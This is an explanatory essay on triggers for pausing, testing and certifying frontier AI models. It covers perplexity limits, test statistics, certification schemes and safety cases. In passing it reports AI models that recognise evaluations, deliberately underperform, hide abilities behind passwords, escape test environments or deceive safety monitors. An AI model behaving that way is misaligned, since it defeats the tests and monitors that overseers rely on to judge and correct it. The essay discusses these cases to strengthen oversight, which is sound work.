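Counting incidents is a bad basis for a trigger. Suppose one company records 20 incidents in a year and another records two. The first may be more careless, run ten times as many agents, or watch them more closely. A rule that suspended any company with more than ten incidents would give companies a reason to watch less. Aviation deals with this partly by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. An AI regime could do the same for minor events and reserve automatic suspension for a few serious kinds, such as a model escaping its test environment. Even then, someone other than the developer needs access to the logs.

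### The share of AI research done by AI

None of the indicators so far would directly show whether AI systems had begun to build their own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how much AI research and development AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A company can collect these figures continuously, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

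The share of AI development work done by AI is hard to define. Lorica asks whether it counts when a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or when an agent runs experiments and selects the best results. The proportion of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but AI could write 90% of the code while people chose every experiment. A company could also keep its figure down by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

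Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Because going from 90% to 99% speeds up research far more than going from zero to 50%, a sensible threshold would be well below the level that people fear. It might be better to measure the speed-up itself by estimating how long the same work would take without AI, but those estimates would come from people who no longer work that way, which could make them unreliable.

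This indicator depends heavily on inside access, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement on earlier models, and the company had to judge whether AI was responsible. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes Anthropic describing this as the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information.

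### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pacing AI development by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The measurement comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of documents, and before reinforcement learning. Given part of a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so better predictions lower both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

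OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began resolving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Those percentages don't show how much the models had changed, so a limit on loss has to be based on experience of what models at each level can do.

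Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

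On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" as part of a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

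Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It therefore lacks most of what a decision trigger needs. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moved only when monitoring reached a stated milestone would be a real one, although nobody has stated the milestone.

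Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as an indicator, because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a reaction collected by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity is also available early, because developers can forecast the loss before a training run and follow it during the run, long before they know what the finished model can do.

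Pretraining loss can also reveal a sudden change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. If the acceleration is real, though, a limit on loss would apply whatever its cause.

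Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

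| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports his timing, finding that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, when labs were turning to reinforcement learning and OpenAI's loss was barely changing.

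Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which "may be a more dangerous path". The labs also can't compare their figures, because each measures loss on its own code.

The difficulty of comparing perplexity between models looks fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did something close to this for 19 open-weight models. He adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and tested them only on text newer than their training data. His main result changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

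That result is relevant to Kaplan's main objection. At a fixed perplexity, the models gained about 6.9 points a year on the capabilities index, which is 52% of the 13.3 points gained by the best models with published weights (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

Even half may be optimistic, because Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would put more effort into everything else. In Kaplan's table, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and OpenAI released the two models only 11 months apart, in May 2024 and April 2025. That is faster than the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov gives as Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier, although the two versions of the index may differ, and the change to reasoning models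 may have been a one-off gain.

A developer could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones are possible. A developer might also have honest reasons to change how its models divide up text or what they learn to predict. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see what it could do.

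They also worry that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Somebody could leak or steal the methods, or a lab could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. They still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, preferably together with a limit on research into better methods. They argue that even a flawed limit would gain some time, and that the labs could amend it later.

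Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, trials in which models try to get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators working inside the labs would check the results. These measures cover much more of the danger, but the capability score is available only after the model has been trained, and the speed-up is hard to define.

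Kaplan's remark about lower bounds suggests how to combine the two proposals. A low loss is good evidence that a model will be capable, while a high loss is no evidence that it won't be. A regime could therefore use loss to require a review or hold up a training run, provided that it never accepted a high loss as a reason to skip the later tests. The other indicators also suit some decisions better than others:

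| Indicator | When people know it | Decisions it suits | Decisions it doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Who must apply, and when to test | Whether a model is safe enough to release |
| Revenue | After each financial year | Which developers carry the heavier duties | Anything about a particular model |
| Perplexity | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Whether a training run needs review or must wait | Whether to skip later tests |
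| Capability tests | During and after training | Which safeguards a model needs, and whether to restrict it | Whether training may begin |
| Estimated risk | While drafting the criteria | Where to set the other thresholds | Individual approvals, until estimates improve |
| Strength of safeguards | Before internal use or release, then at every retest | Whether a capable model may go into use and stay there | Whether to publish a model's weights |
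| Incidents and near misses | After the event | Whether to suspend or investigate | Whether an untried model may start |
| AI's share of AI research | Continuously, but only inside the company | Whether a model may help to build its successor | Whether the public may use a model |

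## How much evidence a decision needs

Whichever indicator a regime uses, the people applying it will seldom know for certain whether a model is dangerous. They may stop a model that was safe enough or let a harmful one continue. How sure they should be before stopping a model depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The probability at which to stop

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the decision-maker knows. Letting the model continue has an expected cost of p × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed danger. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless halt. Stopping is cheaper when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

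> stop when p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a needless halt costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $100 billion, the threshold for stopping is a 1/101, or about 1%, chance that the model is dangerous. An official who is 95% sure that a model is safe should still stop it, because the remaining 5% chance of danger is above that threshold. Kaur (2026) applies the same rule to the decision to release a model in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and also uses a ratio of 100 to 1 as an example.

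People will dispute both costs, and the threshold moves almost in proportion:

| Cost of a needless halt | Missed danger costs $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 9% | 1% |

The federal order of June 2026, which kept two of Anthropic's models offline for just under three weeks, provides some recent evidence on the cost of a halt. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of the company's revenue unchanged, but cut the low end of its market value forecast from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the damage had been reversed. Fortune (2026) was more pessimistic, suggesting that OpenAI might now hesitate to release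 its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. A regulator would also have to count the losses of customers who relied on the models.

A halt can raise or lower the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. When work resumes, the developer gets through the later stages faster and spends less time exposed to the risks of each. Assuming nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, it lowers the total risk in this model if it starts before about month 13 and raises it if it starts later. The result could change if moving faster is itself more dangerous.

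It is even harder to agree on how bad missing a danger would be, because people disagree partly about values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how large a chance of immediate human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the future discounted at 3% a year, three assumptions about this that the paper presents as reasonable give answers of about 45%, 0.28% and 0.001%, and no test of an AI model could settle which is right.

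The formula is still useful when people disagree this much. Officials who put the cost ratio anywhere between 10 and 1,000 would all stop a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous and allow one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, so they need to argue only about the models in between.

The threshold for stopping depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose a developer would bear the whole $1 billion cost of a needless halt, but only $5 billion of a $100 billion disaster, because it couldn't pay any more. If it considered only its own losses, it would stop when the probability of disaster reached about 17%, instead of 1%. A legislature or regulator should therefore set the ratio between the two costs.

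The right threshold also depends on the action. A three-day pause for more tests might cause a hundredth of the losses of a long suspension, so a much weaker suspicion would justify it, provided the testers can learn something in three days.

### What a clean test proves

To apply a 1% threshold, officials have to turn test results into a probability. Suppose experts think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would give harmful help once in 100 trials while a safe one never would. About 240 trials without harmful help would then reduce the 10% to 1%. If a dangerous model would give harmful help only once in 10,000 trials, the same reduction would take about 24,000 trials.

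The 10% in this example is a guess. Statisticians can avoid guessing by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n such trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

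AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that refuses all of them probably has a failure rate below 1 in 174. If the public sent it a million requests of the same kind, it could still answer more than 5,000. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Seven of the eight test sets in Kaur's paper are large enough to be informative about failures that happen about once in 100 trials. They are far too small for rare, catastrophic failures, and if a failure is rare enough, no affordable test of this kind would be large enough. A regulator then needs other evidence and should specify what it is.

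The cyberattack clause given earlier has this weakness. It lets public access resume after 20 attempts with no successes. That is enough to check that the developer has fixed an obvious fault, but it shows only that the success rate is probably below 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts with no successes and up to 30 billion tokens.

The number of runs needed rises further if the model fails occasionally. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software controllers in simulations, calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. With one failure, 77 runs are needed. The number grows very quickly as the true failure rate approaches the threshold.

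AI agents often complete dangerous multi-step tasks too rarely for testers to measure the success rate directly, so testers start the agent at each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task with ten failed attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

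Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success at each step of a four-step task. It would get through all four in a row only once in 10,000 tries, but if it can save its progress after each step, it needs about 40 attempts on average. Because this difference is so large and real attackers can usually save their work, a trigger for multi-step tasks should specify what progress the agent keeps when it fails.

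### Why AI trials are rarely independent or realistic

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. Test prompts often come in families, written from the same template or paraphrasing one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

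Expert attackers create a similar problem because they adapt. If someone tries 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make these corrections. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found comparable problems in newer reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while a Gemini report counted a success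 if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. A reported "0%" may not mean zero failures when the total and the rounding rule are missing.

Real use also differs from the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary requests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test sets are supposed to imitate attackers and most real users aren't attackers. Researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with. But without a reason to think that the test resembles real use, evaluators can't use a clean result to put a limit on how often the model will fail in public.

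The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues depends on a similar assumption, that an agent is no more likely to succeed in the real world than from the starting points testers prepared. Testing can't confirm this. A regulator could compare test results with incidents after release, but the model would already be in use.

### Testing more than once

A 5% standard allows a false alarm in one test out of twenty. If officials look at the accumulating results five times and stop the model the first time the results cross the 5% line, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false alarm rates above 8% with two looks and 11% with four. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks constantly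 is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Developers can take advantage of the same effect. A model with a 10% chance of passing a test will pass at least once in five tries 41% of the time. If the rules require only one pass, the developer can keep trying and submit the best result.

Banning retests would be unreasonable, since a developer may have fixed the fault. A regime could instead require developers to register every test before running it and report all the results. It could also require two passes in a row, each on fresh questions. The weak model's chance of getting through in five tries would then fall from 41% to about 5%, if the results are independent. A good model with a 90% chance of passing each test would get through on the first try only 81% of the time, so some safe models would have to wait.

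Medical researchers have dealt with repeated looks for decades, because they often need to decide whether to end a trial early. They usually judge a result by its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment does nothing. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes several ways of adjusting the usual standard of p < 0.05. For a trial with five looks, the Pocock method requires about p < 0.016 at every look. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are extremely strict at the early looks, when a few patients can swing the result, and relax to about p < 0.04 at the last. They add little to the sample size needed. In the online simulations, a single early look raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

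These methods require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward if recruitment is slow. Alpha spending, a method from the statisticians Lan and DeMets, is more flexible. It spreads the 5% risk of a false positive, called alpha, over the trial, using a formula that sets how much of that risk researchers may have used by the time they have collected a given share of the data. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a version that behaves like the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries and uses only about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points in the first half of the trial.

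A Brazilian stroke trial used alpha spending. It compared ordinary care with and without a procedure to remove the clot, and the researchers planned looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of the 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The boundary for stopping at the first look was p < 0.0125. At that look, which covered 174 patients, the odds of a less disabled outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and the p-value was 0.004. The researchers stopped enrolling on the recommendation of the trial's monitoring board and steering committee. Among all 221 patients who had joined by then, the odds were 2.28 times as high, close to the early result.

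Such a board consists of experts who aren't running the trial. They and a statistician see the interim results for each treatment, while the researchers and the sponsor get only a recommendation. Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat the boundaries as guidance and consider everything else they know. This matters most when a treatment may be doing harm. Another trial, of an Alzheimer's drug, ended after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because some had serious signs of liver damage and the possible benefits no longer justified the risk.

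An AI regime could copy the independent board and the advance planning, but it should adapt the boundaries, which are meant to stop researchers from declaring success too early. In AI certification, declaring success means passing the model, so the strict early boundary should apply to passes. If a missed danger is a hundred times as harmful as a needless halt, an early alarm should need much less evidence than an early pass.

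Officials who monitor a model already in use can't plan five looks at the data, because monitoring has no set end. Newer methods let them look as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains these methods as betting against the claim being tested, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers at most 1% of the time. A tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true rate is 10%. Each harmful answer multiplies the money by 10, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.91. If the developer is right, the tester has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the test runs. Two harmful answers in the first 18 would bring the total above $20.

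Zhou and colleagues adapt the method to auditors who choose each question after seeing the last answer, and sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. The method is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Failing to find a weakness proves that the model is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any weakness that existed.

### Tests that err in one direction

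More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct a fault that every trial shares, such as a poor method of drawing out an ability.

Testers can measure this fault by trying their method on a model known to have the ability. In Kaur's invented example, expert attackers succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail against a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Testers using an ordinary set of prompts might need about 4,400 clean trials to get the same evidence. But if the attackers also succeed against 90% of safe models, their failure doesn't change the odds. Developers often build suitable comparison models, yet almost none report how well their methods work on them. A certification body could easily require that figure before accepting a clean result.

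*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that models can also often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability in frontier models. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Knecht and colleagues, reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

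That was probably the right decision for an evaluator, but a certification regime also has to specify what happens next. If "no assessment" counts as "no danger found", models that are hard to test have an advantage. It would be safer to treat the result as missing and apply the rules' default for missing tests.

Some models can also deliberately perform below their ability, which makes a clean result less reassuring still.

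### Safety margins

If tests tend to understate a danger, a regime can set its threshold below the level considered dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, suggests setting the threshold for self-replication several levels before a model can copy itself. The gap between a reactor's automatic shutdown point and its safety limit has the same purpose.

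The size of the margin should depend on the errors it has to cover. Suppose a regulator considers a model unacceptable if it succeeds in 40% of attacks. As mentioned earlier, a larger token budget improved some models' results by up to 59%, so a model that scores 25% with a small token budget might reach 40% with a larger one. The threshold therefore has to be 25% or lower. If scores also vary by 5 points by chance, and models gain another 5 points from new tools before the next test, the threshold falls to 15%.

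With a margin of that size, every model that scores between 15% and 40% faces restrictions, although some of them are safe enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) warns that cautious statistics may force developers to retrain or abandon such models. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds under very general conditions but often overstates the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7%, compared with 1% from the 3/n rule. A developer would need about 15,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1%. This extra caution comes entirely from the choice of formula, so a regulator could avoid it by choosing a more exact one.

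Safety margins can also build up unintentionally. If the testers double their estimate to be safe, the analysts double it again, and the official then halves the threshold, the result is eight times as strict as the cost calculation required. It would be better for the testers and analysts to report their best estimates and their uncertainty, and for the official to add a single margin and publish the reason for it.

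A margin is less disruptive if crossing it has a mild consequence. If a model scores 15%, the rules might require a longer test with a full token budget, and reserve suspension for models that still score too high. The longer test would clear many of the safe models within days. A margin works only for errors whose size people can roughly estimate. A model that hides an ability completely may score zero, and no margin below 40% would catch it.

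## Starting: permission to train, to use and to release

*Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require one permission to train a large model and another to deploy it. Much of the work for the deployment permission would take place during training. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would take the FAA's role.

### From compute report to deployment card

The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. The project needs certification if that amount exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The regulator can also require certification for a project slightly below the threshold, or for one whose unusual design might make the model more capable than expected for its compute.

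The developer then applies for permission to train. A board of senior inspectors and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application, in which the developer has to:

- describe the model's design, its training data and how people will use it
- give a schedule for each stage of training, including the number of operations
- predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each
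- set out the safety measures it will use during training
- show that its data centres can keep out the attackers the model is likely to attract.

The board has no model to examine yet, so it concentrates on the developer's predictions of the model's abilities, which also determine how much protection the training run needs. The developer has good reason to make them accurate, because it pays for unnecessary protection if it predicts too much ability, and the board may pause the run if the model exceeds the forecast. The safety measures must also cover abilities somewhat beyond those predicted, in case the forecast is slightly too low.

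During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the scores with its predictions. If a score falls outside the margin of error, the developer has to revise its later predictions. If those predictions rise a lot, it also has to tighten security. The board can pause the run if it would probably have refused permission based on the revised predictions. An extreme case would be a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

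The developer can restore confidence by getting its next predictions right. It doesn't have to explain the surprise, because often nobody can. *Certified Safe* leaves the pause to the board's discretion, so training would continue if the board couldn't agree. A deadline like the one for reactor cores that don't behave as predicted would fix that.

While the model trains, the regulator and the developer write two documents. The certification basis lists every requirement the model must meet before deployment, and the certification plan gives the tests for each one. The FAA's requirements are very specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway, and emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them,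 including one for the stairs between its decks. Similarly, if saved copies of an AI model suggest that it will be able to browse the web on its own, the regulator might also require it to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

*Certified Safe* recommends that every requirement for AI have a test that reliably separates models that meet it from models that don't, but it doesn't supply the list of requirements. It also recommends that early lists lean towards general principles, since regulators will have little experience. Following both recommendations will be hard, because a more general requirement is less likely to have a reliable test.

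After training, the developer runs the tests and submits the results as they come in. The regulator has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and may add tests of its own. FAA pilots likewise fly a new aircraft to check the manufacturer's data. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model, or ask for a narrower permission, such as access for selected customers only. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so many developers would probably prefer the narrower permission.

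A developer that passes gets a deployment card that states how it may use the model. Any other use is illegal. The card can also require monitoring and a way to shut the model down. A separate document covers later checks and changes.

### Where the scheme could fail

*Certified Safe* judges that approval won't work unless people do much more to solve five of the problems it describes.

A developer could evade the process after training. It might secretly copy an uncertified model for its own engineers, or get approval for one model and deploy another. Researchers have also produced "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until somebody enters the password, so regulators could test a model without seeing what it can do once deployed. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators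 found out when an employee defied instructions and told them, which is why the proposal emphasizes protecting whistleblowers.

The list of requirements may be incomplete. Regulators usually write such a list by imagining each way a product could do harm and adding a requirement to prevent it. For example, pilots might become incapacitated, so a flight attendant must be able to get into the cockpit. AI regulators have very few accidents to learn from, compared with decades of them in aviation, so they may leave out harms that nobody has thought of, or write separate requirements for two safeguards that turn out to fail together.

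Even with a complete list, developers would need a reliable test for every item. The FAA can require that the calculated risk from a commercial space launch stay below 0.0001 expected casualties, because engineers can model debris, toxic gas and blast waves. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for most harms from AI, and clean test results have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

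The compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 FLOP, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would need a lower threshold to catch dangerous models that developers had trained efficiently, but a higher one to keep the number of applications manageable. The proposal suggests tiers, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. This would reduce the regulator's workload, but a small, efficient and dangerous model could still end up in the bottom tier.

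The fifth is the burden on American companies, which became the main issue when the White House considered a review of its own.

### Pass marks in China

China already has numerical start criteria, though for a different set of dangers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November, covers AI services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It supports the system under which companies register these services with the authorities.

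It lists 31 risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discriminatory risks and at least 20 for each of the others.

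The standard also applies before training. The provider must check a random sample from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collecting the data, it must check again and filter whatever it keeps.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test what the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and health. According to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, the provider tests 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Regulators elsewhere could usefully copy the second test, because it stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

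If a test has a single pass mark, a model can pass it while failing completely on one risk. Suppose a provider tests a model on all 2,000 questions, and it gives a forbidden answer to all 50 on promoting terrorism but to none of the others. It scores 97.5% and passes. A regime could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk.

The 90% figure would also be far too lenient for catastrophic harms. A service that gives a biased answer to one test question in ten may be tolerable, but not one that gives usable weapons advice that often. The list also has no separate category for helping to make weapons or for a model escaping human control. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology add that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they produce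 new models.

### Self-assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act has a start criterion for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers do the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. Outside bodies take part for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside certification.

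As passed, the Act applied these requirements to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

A conformity assessment covers a particular use of AI, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model needs one, but the model's developer doesn't. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the riskiest models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

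The code contains something close to a start criterion. A company that signs it must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable and why, and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has decided that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them or hold the model back.

This decision comes earlier than most legal duties, and it requires the company to commit before it sees the results. But the company chooses the levels and decides whether its model is within them. It also has some freedom over what is covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian duties, applies to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use in some cases, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

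### Safety cases

A pass mark requires the same kind of evidence from every developer, whereas in a safety case the developer uses its own evidence to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer begins with a main claim, such as "our staff can use this model to write code without serious harm to anyone outside the company". It then breaks this down into smaller claims, perhaps that the model can't get out of its test environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that the company could stop the model in time, and gives evidence for each.

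*Certified Safe* proposes using such arguments for requirements that are too abstract for a single test. It recommends drawing them as trees in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. A regime can therefore use pass marks where a good test exists and arguments elsewhere.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it can address a danger that the rules' writers did not foresee. It also shows a reviewer which step to challenge. Some researchers would also assign a probability to every claim and combine them into a figure for the whole case. The result depends heavily on how the claims support the conclusion. If the conclusion needs 30 separate claims to be true and each is 99.7% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only about 91%. If any one of three barriers is enough to prevent the harm, and each fails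 one time in ten, all three fail only once in a thousand. Both calculations assume that the errors are independent. This assumption is dangerous for the barriers, because a model that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive another like it.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. Volkswagen misled regulators for some time with technical-sounding explanations. Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. A reviewer needs enough expertise to find a weak step in the argument and enough independence to refuse permission because of it, more of both than checking a result against a pass mark requires.

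OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't settle what should happen if the documents fall short. A strict regime would not let the run continue until the developer could make a convincing case.

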